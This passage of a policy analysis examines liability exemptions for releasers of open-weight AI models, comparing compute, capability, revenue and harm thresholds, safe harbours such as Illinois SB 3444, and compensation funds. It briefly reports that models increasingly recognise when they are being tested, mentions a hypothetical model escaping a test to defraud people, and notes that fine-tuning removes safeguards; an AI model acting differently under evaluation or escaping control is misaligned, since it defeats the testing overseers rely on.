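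### Whether the states should decide

The best argument for a single federal rule is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that sells access to a model can refuse customers in a state whose law it dislikes, but no company can keep published weights out of a single state. Under the ARCH Act, a state could apply its law whenever someone had accessed the model from within its borders, even if the catastrophe happened elsewhere. Courts might not allow this, but if they did, one legislature could in practice determine the legal risk of publishing weights anywhere in the country.

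This is a good reason for Congress to act, but it does not show that releasers should be free of liability. The AI LEAD Act would also give victims a national claim, but it would not create a uniform rule because states could add stronger protections. Makers of cars and power tools already sell the same products in fifty states with different tort laws. Their experience suggests that a large company can manage these differences, though perhaps a volunteer could not.

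Supporters of the White House position can also argue that a criminal deserves the blame for a crime, and that developers should not have to guess how strangers will misuse a general tool. That argument is persuasive when a model adds little to what criminals can already do, but much less so when the developer's own tests showed that the model could take over a hospital's network. Existing tort law can distinguish between these cases, at least in principle, but a blanket ban on liability for third parties' crimes could not.

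Republican senators at Hawley's hearing stressed the need to keep up with China. Liability that fell only on American developers could help their Chinese competitors. Under the AI LEAD Act's rule on deployers, an American business that chose a Chinese model might be liable for its defects. This partly addresses the concern, though it would not affect a criminal's choice between American and Chinese models.

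The administration's position has become less clear. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But most existing liability law is state tort law, and the White House proposal from March would remove part of it. If the administration relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe, it would have to leave victims someone to sue, and after a crime committed with downloaded weights, whoever released them may be the only party worth suing.

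## Exemptions that end at a compute or capability threshold

A law could keep an open-source exemption for weak models and withdraw it from powerful ones. A student who posts a small model would stay protected, while someone who publishes a model that could shut down a hospital would face ordinary liability. It is hard to find a measure of power that releasers can check before they publish and that matches the danger to victims. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is fairly easy to estimate but predicts danger poorly, and a threshold at the European Union's level would affect hardly any noncommercial releasers. Capability tests predict danger better, but their results come late and are often uncertain.

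### The European precedent

The closest working precedent is the EU AI Act, which regulates developers but does not deal with compensation. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider of a free and open-source model may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to businesses that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

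These exceptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", which depends on whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then meet the same duties as the maker of a closed model, such as testing for serious risks, reducing them, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) objects that several of these measures achieve little once the weights are public.

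The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so the Act allows exceptions. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. This rule suits open-weight models because downloaders can remove the safeguards.

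The guidelines are "not applicable to other Union laws, including on liability". The Act's main penalty is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and none of that money goes to victims. Victims might benefit indirectly from the tests the Act requires, which could show what a releaser knew before publishing the model.

The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so its open-source exceptions mainly help businesses that give models away. The product liability exemption helps people who act outside commerce, so a company could avoid some paperwork for a small free model under the Act and still be strictly liable if the model injured someone. The Commission does not count a licence as open-source if it makes large users obtain separate permission, so Llama and Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for the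 Act's exceptions whatever their size.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed many parts of the Act but not the articles on systemic risk, so the 10^25 threshold remains in place. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and it does not appear to have made one since.

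### Estimating a model's compute

Language models learn from text that the developer has split into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses N parameters for each token and trains on D tokens, the total is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission's version of the formula counts all parameters, but it is meant for models that use all of them for every token.

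The developers of the following models published the figures needed for the same calculation. It leaves out most training after the main run.

| Open-weight model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
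| Apertus 70B (Swiss public institutions, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

There seem to be no reliable compute figures for the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, but a rough guess is possible for Kimi K3. If it uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters as K2 did, it uses about 90 billion per token. Training on 30 trillion tokens would then take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but far below 10^26. Counting all 2.8 trillion parameters by mistake would give 5 × 10^26, so a law needs to specify how to count operations as well as the threshold.

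An exemption that ended at 10^25 operations would therefore exclude Llama 3.1 405B and probably Kimi K3, while one that ended at 10^26 would exclude none of these models. Apertus, one of the largest models from noncommercial developers, would keep the exemption at either threshold. Almost all organisations that can afford to train a model with more than 10^25 operations are companies, and a court might treat their releases as commercial anyway. Adding the threshold to the European product liability exemption would matter mainly if a company persuaded a court that its free release was noncommercial.

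Close cases would be hard to settle in court. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations when it had really used 1.1 × 10^25. A regulator can ask for more detail, but a victim's whole claim might depend on which figure is right. The victim could count the parameters in the downloaded model but could not see how many tokens the developer had trained it on. It would be fairer to make the releaser prove that its model was below the threshold.

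### The higher line in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. The law has no exception for open-weight models. It gives victims no claim for damages, and only the state's attorney general can seek its civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

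The ARCH Act uses the same number. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes 10^26 as a limit on which models the bill covers, but in the institute's full text it limits which developers are covered. Under the full text, a company that has carried out one training run of that size could be liable for any model it makes that is capable of catastrophic harm, however little compute that model took. This is better for victims, because a company can use a huge closed model to make a small and powerful open one. But the bill would not cover a laboratory that had never done such a large run.

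SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for derivative models. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars, would have become the developer of the result. Smaller changes would have left the original developer with duties concerning the altered model. Under the European guidelines, people who modify a model normally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of its original training compute.

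Someone who removes a model's safeguards needs far less compute than either rule's threshold. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train it originally. An exemption based only on the compute used for the alteration would protect this person, even if the original releaser had lost its own exemption. Counting the original compute as well would remove that protection, but it would also expose to liability a volunteer who had fine-tuned the same model to take better medical notes.

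### Why compute is a poor guide to danger

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. DeepSeek's V3 soon provided some evidence for this. It was released five months after Llama 3.1 405B and trained with less than a tenth of the compute, yet it did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. De Gregorio notes that DeepSeek-R1, a further-trained version of V3, scored over 90% on a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The test was multiple-choice, and carrying out an attack is much harder, but a threshold of 10^25 operations would still have placed R1 among the weak models.

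Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold less reliable over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 training operations in December 2026 would take only 10^25 by early 2029.

Meanwhile, as developers use more compute for training, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are far from the most advanced. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably soon pass the European threshold. In October, Sacks warned that a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which would set the threshold at 10^25, would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Raising the threshold would spare those companies but also exempt more models that are dangerous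 despite using little compute.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link further. Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on a trillion tokens generated by a model that uses 200 billion. Training takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, and generating the text takes about 4 × 10^23. The total is less than 6 × 10^23, even if the stronger model took 10^26 to train. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate the text if the text is not publicly available, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

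Legislators could cover distilled models explicitly. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The ARCH Act could make the developer of the stronger model share liability for a distilled one, unless its contribution was too remote. Taken literally, this might make an American company pay for a disaster caused by a Chinese model trained on its outputs without permission. That seems hard to justify if the company tried to prevent the copying.

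Even without distillation, developers increasingly improve their models after the main training run, as Bengio and colleagues report. Some of these improvements come from letting a model compute more while it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides how much of this computation to allow, so a releaser cannot permanently set the model's abilities at release.

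Compute thresholds also work poorly for combined models. If someone merges the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the guidelines require adding the two figures, so the merged model crosses the European threshold even if it is hardly better than either original. A program that passes work back and forth between the same two models leaves each below the threshold, although together they might do more than the merged model.

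Finally, models trained with very little compute can cause some serious harms. The Commission estimates that one image generator with a billion parameters took about 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A model of that size could produce fake nude images. The 2026 amendments ban the supply of AI systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, unless producing them would take significant technical modification. This ban has no compute threshold, and a liability exemption could likewise exclude particular uses.

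### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. De Gregorio wants controls to focus on specific abilities, such as consistently writing working exploits for critical flaws, and regulators to adjust compute thresholds based on test results. A liability exemption could similarly end once a model shows a defined ability to carry out attacks.

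Someone would have to run the tests. Developers know their models best, but those that wanted to keep their exemption would have a reason not to test thoroughly. Government evaluators are more independent, and British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its release. Since August, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face hosts millions of models, so governments would need compute or some other simple measure to decide which ones to test.

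The best time to test is before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Evaluators should also test a version without safeguards. Even after such testing, people may find better ways to use the model, and a court that retested it after an attack might use tools that did not exist at release. Ending the exemption because of the later test would help more victims, but volunteers could lose their protection years after publishing a model they could not withdraw. Fixing a model's status at release would be more predictable, but people harmed through abilities discovered later would have to prove negligence.

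The law must also define a positive result. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time and could keep its exemption by chance. Evaluators would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. At AISI's estimate of $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2, this would cost about $2,700, so missing a capability by chance is one of the easier problems to fix.

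Tests can miss a model's dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could happen because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models like these might keep their exemption if the law ended it only for a proven dangerous ability, but many capable models would lose it if releasers had to rule the ability out. Requiring releasers to rule it out seems better for a large company releasing a model close to the best available, but a student could not afford to meet that requirement.

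A law could reduce the burden on students by exempting all models below a low compute threshold and testing only those above it. This would miss some small distilled models, but most volunteers would know whether they were exempt.

Legislators would also have to decide whether the threshold should rise as AI improves. Under the AI Act, "high-impact" capabilities are those that match the most advanced models of the time, so the standard rises every year. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by a few months, so some releasers could argue that theirs fell short. A moving standard makes sense if older abilities become less dangerous as defenders catch up, but someone may still be able to use an old model to break into a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

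### The size of the developer

A law could instead base the exemption on the developer's revenue. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in revenue the previous year. Developers, including volunteers, can check their revenue before publishing, without testing the model. A revenue threshold also directs claims towards organisations that can pay.

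Revenue can be a misleading measure of wealth. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below California's revenue threshold, but investors valued the company at tens of billions of dollars the following summer. A liability law would do better to consider assets or market value as well as revenue. It should also include parent companies' wealth, because otherwise a rich developer could release its weights through a small subsidiary.

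A size threshold does nothing about a small organisation with a dangerous model, so governments would have to deal with that danger through regulation before release.

### The scale of the harm

The last option is to keep the exemption for ordinary injuries and end it for disasters. The ARCH Act's threshold of 100 deaths is an example. A court can apply such a threshold without predicting what a model might do, because the harm has already happened.

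Regulators who apply similar harm thresholds before a release still have to forecast the harm. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block models that pose a risk of harm on about the same scale, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the draft bill determines who can recover damages.

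A harm threshold used to limit compensation treats people with the same injury very differently. If an attack killed 99 people, their families would have to prove negligence, but one more death could give all of the families a strict liability claim. If each death counted as 10 million dollars of harm, the releaser's potential strict liability would jump from nothing to 1 billion dollars. The ARCH Act reduces this disparity slightly by adding up deaths over twelve months, but a family bereaved in January might have to wait until December to learn whether it had a claim.

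A harm threshold also weakens deterrence. Weil wants courts to use smaller accidents to charge developers for the risk of a disaster, but the threshold would rule out strict liability for most of those accidents. It also gives victims their strongest claim when the damage is most likely to exceed what the releaser can pay. In the insulin example, by contrast, the university group might well have enough money to compensate the widow for one death, but she would not have a strict liability claim.

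## Exemptions that depend on how a model is released

A law could instead protect releasers from some or all claims if they took certain precautions, which lawyers call a safe harbour. Releasers that skipped the precautions would face ordinary or stricter liability. This approach appeals to people on both sides of the argument about openness because it is meant to make models safer without stopping anyone from publishing them.

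Exempting developers from liability in exchange for precautions makes sense only if the precautions make released weights less dangerous and a court can check that the developer took them. The evidence is strongest for filtering training data and thin for most other precautions. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered developers this kind of exemption but required little more than a published safety plan. Even a much better law would leave some victims without compensation, because a carefully released model can still lead to deaths.

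### Precautions worth rewarding

Testing is the obvious place to start, as long as it covers a version of the model without safeguards. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by AISI that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. To account for this risk, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing the model in August 2025. It concluded that even this copy fell short of the level it classes as high risk.

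Testing prevents harm only if a bad result changes what the developer does. As the GLM-5.3 case showed, strengthening the safety controls may not be enough. A court could check which version the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to make it dangerous, and whether the developer had decided beforehand which results would stop the release.

In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material largely failed to teach the models the missing knowledge, and the filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. The models could still use the information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill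 as finding it to exploit it.

A court could examine the developer's filtering rules and a sample of the data. It could also ask an expert to test whether the released model lacks the filtered knowledge, since anyone can download the weights. The other precautions can't be checked from the weights, so a court would have to rely on the developer's records.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to selected testers or through its own servers, and publishes the weights later. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Nobody appears to have measured whether the delay prevented any attacks, and two weeks is very little time for a hospital to update its software. The release dates would be easy to prove in court, but a law that required only a delay would exempt a developer that waited 30 days and did nothing. The court should therefore also ask what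 the developer learned and changed during the delay.

Other people can learn from documentation what the developer trained, how it tested the model and what it found. Gomes reports that the number of companies publishing safety frameworks for their most advanced models more than doubled in 2025, which shows that the practice is spreading but not that it prevents harm. Documentation probably helps most with accidents, since a criminal would ignore any warning in it. If the makers of the insulin model disclosed that they had never tested it on children, a pump company could avoid selling it for use in children.

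Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, would have given developers a safe harbour from lawsuits in return for documentation of this kind. The bill concerned AI used by professionals such as doctors, whose training lets them read the documents and decide whether to trust the model. That reasoning doesn't extend to strangers whom a model injures. In either case, a court could compare the documents with the developer's internal results, and a developer that had published false documents should lose its protection.

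Finally, a releaser could provide a channel for researchers and users to report dangers. Since a releaser cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, it could respond only by publishing a warning or a corrected version, or by asking hosts to remove a dangerous derivative. There seems to be no good evidence that reporting channels have reduced harm from released weights, but they are cheap, and a court could easily check whether anyone answered the reports. Releasers may not set them up without a safe harbour, because victims could use the reports as evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

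Gomes regards testing and staged release as only a first filter against the most foreseeable harms. This seems right, and suggests that a law should reward a combination of precautions suited to the model's dangers. A student releasing a small model might only need to publish honest documentation and respond to reports of problems.

### The Illinois shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, better known as SB 3444, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person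 did it.

These definitions have odd results. After the hundredth death in an attack with one of these weapons, the victims' families could all lose the right to sue the developer for negligence, whereas under the ARCH Act that death would strengthen their claim. SB 3444 also would not have covered a cyberattack that a criminal directed from start to finish, however many people died, because it would involve neither a listed type of weapon nor an AI acting by itself.

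The bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. It treated open and closed models alike. Few open-weight models are likely to reach either threshold, so most of the benefit would have gone to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it until the model's release. At release, it also had to publish a report summarising its test results and what it had done about any risks. It would lose the exemption if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

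The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details. It had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside testers but did not have to use any. The bill set no minimum for the tests and did not require anyone to remove the model's safeguards first. A developer could therefore have met the bill's testing requirements by promising to ask its model 20 questions, asking them and publishing a summary.

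Some developers could have qualified even more easily. The bill waived both documents if the developer foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A company that had tested a model on its own servers might have relied on this waiver when it later released the weights, though a victim could argue that the same model is riskier once nobody can monitor it. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by accepting the EU's safety requirements for advanced models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, though the bill did not require them to do well in those tests. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's similar law, so a developer that already obeyed California's SB 53 might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything more.

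OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that transparency laws should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because companies are often liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible", because it would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement.

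In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour in SB 3444. It said it had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbour for an endorsement (Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made publishing a protocol a condition of the safe harbour rather than a separate duty. Without the safe harbour, the bill would have done almost nothing. According to Transformer, the bill's sponsor had also described it as OpenAI's initiative.

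The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times, then returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote, according to the legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs* describes as requiring outside audits of the leading developers.

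A published protocol should not be enough to earn immunity. Publication helps a court compare a developer's conduct with its promises. But if the developer chooses those promises, the law gives it a reason to promise very little. A company that promised thorough tests and missed one could lose its immunity, while a less cautious company that promised little kept it. A legislature that wanted to offer immunity would have to set minimum precautions itself or give that job to someone independent of the developer.

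### Risk tiers and private certificates

In the R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, Haiman Wong (2025) suggests that Congress consider liability shields based on the risk of each type of open-source project. Developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, could have broad protection when others misuse those models. The R Street Institute (2025) repeated the recommendation that July, alongside voluntary federal guidelines on deploying open-source AI securely.

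This works for a model that only marks spelling tests. It is much harder to assign a tier to a general model, because the same weights can teach chemistry to schoolchildren and help someone who wants to misuse chemistry. A tier based on the developer's stated purpose would be easy to exploit, while one based on what the model can do would require someone to run the capability tests discussed earlier.

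*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private organisations, licensed by a government commission, set safety standards for AI developers and audit their members every year. Developers could choose whether to join one. In return, a certified developer would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable if its own use of a model hurt someone, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

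Developers might look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, ending the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but the threat works less well for open weights. A company that hosts its model could switch it off until it found another certifier, whereas a releaser could not withdraw the copies already in use. The law would need to specify whether the releaser remained protected against claims involving those copies. If so, revocation would not help the people they harmed. Otherwise, the releaser could face claims because of the certifier's failings.

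Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. Ball also argues that negligence would in practice become strict liability for open-weight models, because a developer could always have been more careful by not releasing the weights. That is a real danger if juries look only at risk, but negligence depends on what was reasonable, and a court can take the benefits of openness into account. The comparison with electricity is weaker when a developer knows its model can write exploits, because a power company doesn't provide plans for committing a crime.

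Ball suggests that open-weight models could have their own standards. These would have to focus on what happens before release, because an annual audit can do little about weights that are already public.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) also proposes a safe harbour for developers, but from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The leading American laboratories want to work together against theft and distillation of their models. Laboratories that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

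Someone injured by one of those models could sue as before, though the evaluation might help the developer show that it had been careful. But unlike the other proposals, the plan rewards developers for publishing weights rather than for publishing them safely, so it would depend heavily on evaluators who were willing to fail a model when its release was due.

### The open-source steward

Some laws grant exemptions based only on the licence. According to Slater, California revised a law on age checks so that it no longer covers people who distribute an operating system under terms that let others "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. A court could apply that test quickly. If it were used to decide liability, though, it would protect a multinational as readily as a student and give neither a reason to take precautions.

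The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for products containing software, has a more useful category, the "open-source software steward". This is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but does not sell it as a manufacturer. Its duties fall between those of manufacturers, who have the full set, and those of people who supply free software outside commercial activity, whom the Act mostly leaves out. A steward must have a security policy, deal with vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in the software's development. Regulators cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Most of the Act is due to apply from December 2027.

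A legislature could treat some releasers in the same way. If the university group behind the insulin model kept maintaining it for pump companies, the group could reasonably write down how it tests for overdoses, answer reports and warn the companies about a fault, even without a manufacturer's budget.

The steward category would need changing before it could handle dangerous models. It depends on sustained support, so an organisation that published a powerful model and then ignored it might have no duties, even though its model would be no safer. The duties also suit software that people regularly update, but many copies of a model will never be updated. The Act deals with security and doesn't compensate victims, though a steward's breach might help a victim prove negligence in some countries.

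### A careful release that still causes deaths

Suppose a company can take all five precautions for 3 million dollars before it publishes a model. The precautions would reduce the chance that someone uses the model in a deadly attack from 4% to 1%. An attack would kill 20 people and cause 200 million dollars of harm, at 10 million dollars per death. The company could afford to pay that amount. The precautions are worth taking because they cost 3 million dollars and reduce the expected harm by 6 million, from 8 million to 2 million.

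The company is negligent only if it skips the precautions, and the families then have a one-in-four chance of proving negligence after an attack. Under strict liability, we assume that the families can prove a defect and causation whether or not the company takes the precautions. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and excludes legal costs.

| Rule | Company's expected cost without precautions | Company's expected cost with precautions | Company's choice | Average paid to families after an attack |
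|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Negligence | 2 | 3 | Skips them | 50 |
| Negligence, with immunity for careful releasers | 2 | 3 | Skips them | 50 |
| Strict liability, with immunity for careful releasers | 8 | 3 | Takes them | 0 |
| Strict liability for everyone | 8 | 5 | Takes them | 200 |

Where releasers are liable only for negligence, giving careful ones immunity adds little incentive, because a careful company would usually win its case anyway. Immunity would spare it some legal costs and the risk of a mistaken verdict, but a safe harbour is a strong incentive only if releasers outside it face stricter liability. In Europe, noncommercial releasers are already exempt from strict liability. If that exemption depended on taking precautions, releasers with enough money to fear a claim would have a reason to take them.

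With strict liability for careless releasers and immunity for careful ones, the company takes the precautions, which prevent three out of four attacks. But if an attack still happens, the 20 families get nothing from the company, even though it has the money. They could sue the attacker, who probably can't pay. Any other compensation would have to come from insurance or a public fund.

Strict liability for everyone would produce the same precautions and pay the families in full, so the argument for a safe harbour depends on the useful releases that strict liability would prevent. In this example, a company that expected to gain 4 million dollars from publishing the weights would go ahead if its total cost was 3 million but not if it was 5 million.

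### Immunity or a presumption

A law could also give releasers that meet the conditions a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which is weaker than immunity. A court would assume that the releaser had been careful, but the victim could bring evidence that it had not.

Suppose the company's emails show that, a week before release, a tester found that new software for running AI agents greatly increased the model's success in simulated attacks. The manager decided that repeating the tests would take too long. The company had met every condition on the list, and its conduct looks careless but perhaps not reckless. The families would probably lose if the company had immunity that only recklessness could remove, but under a presumption they could show the emails to a jury and might win.

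A presumption of care may protect releasers less than it appears to, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would make a real difference only if the law required unusually strong evidence to rebut it or let judges dismiss weak cases early. It is also no defence to strict liability. Ball accepts that replacing immunity with a presumption might deter some developers from joining the certification scheme. Another of Ball's options is to keep full immunity for smaller harms and use a presumption above a limit such as $500 million of property damage. This would preserve some claims after a disaster, but the family of a single victim would still have no claim.

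California considered all of these approaches in one bill, SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving "civil immunity" for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. By May, the bill had only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final version became law in September 2026 and has neither protection. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm.

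The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for auditors, and developers can choose whether to hire one. Auditors may accept a fee from the company they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Connecticut's legislature has approved a similar voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, which promotes the idea. Ball was a fellow there.

California's rule gives releasers the least certainty of the three, so it also rewards them least for taking precautions. Its one large advantage for open-weight models is that a court can look at what the auditor did. If the auditor tested the model only with its safeguards in place, but the attacker had removed them, the court can give the audit very little weight.

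## Insurance and compensation funds

Under liability rules alone, a victim gets nothing if the attacker has no money and the releaser is exempt, bankrupt or out of reach. Insurance and compensation funds can pay in these cases because others have contributed money in advance or promised to. The United States has such schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, and European countries have them for people hit by uninsured drivers. EU law lets member states create similar schemes for defective products, including AI, though the Dutch government has declined to create one and the German bill did not include one. A fund for harm from open-weight models would need someone to charge, since the models are released for free, and a way to decide which harms to cover. Such a fund need not make releasers careless if careful ones pay less.

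### What European law allows

Article 8(5) of the European Union's product liability directive applies when victims go uncompensated because nobody can be held liable under the directive, or because the liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states then "may use existing national sectoral compensation schemes or establish new ones under national law". Private funding is preferable under the article, but the preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024) allows each state to choose public or private funding.

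This would help only some victims of open-weight models. The harm must come from a defective product, so the family of a patient killed in the hospital attack would still have to show that the model was defective. The article would not cover the hospital's own losses, and it doesn't clearly help a victim when a solvent foreign developer ignores a judgment.

It is also doubtful that the article applies to exempt software, since the directive as a whole does not. For the same reason, a member state could probably create its own fund for people like the widow in the insulin example.

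The Dutch government has declined to set up any new scheme. According to its explanatory memorandum, its general policy is to add nothing to what a directive requires, and it wants to avoid regulatory burdens (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The German government's bill of February 2026 contains no scheme either (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). No member state appears to have created one for AI.

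Older schemes might compensate some victims. EU countries must have a fund for victims of violent intentional crime, but the amounts vary, and it is unclear whether shutting down a hospital's computers would count as violent.

### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much American nuclear operators can owe the public after an accident and ensures they can pay up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives figures for July 2025. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average cost of about $1.5 million a year. If damage exceeds that amount, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. A further charge of up to 5% brings the total for both layers to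 just over $16 billion. If damage exceeds that total, Congress must decide whether to provide more.

Nuclear liability claims can include incidents caused by theft or sabotage, so victims are still covered when a criminal is involved. In the most serious accidents, operators must also give up the defence that they were not at fault. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later settled a class action, paying a total of about $71 million, including legal costs.

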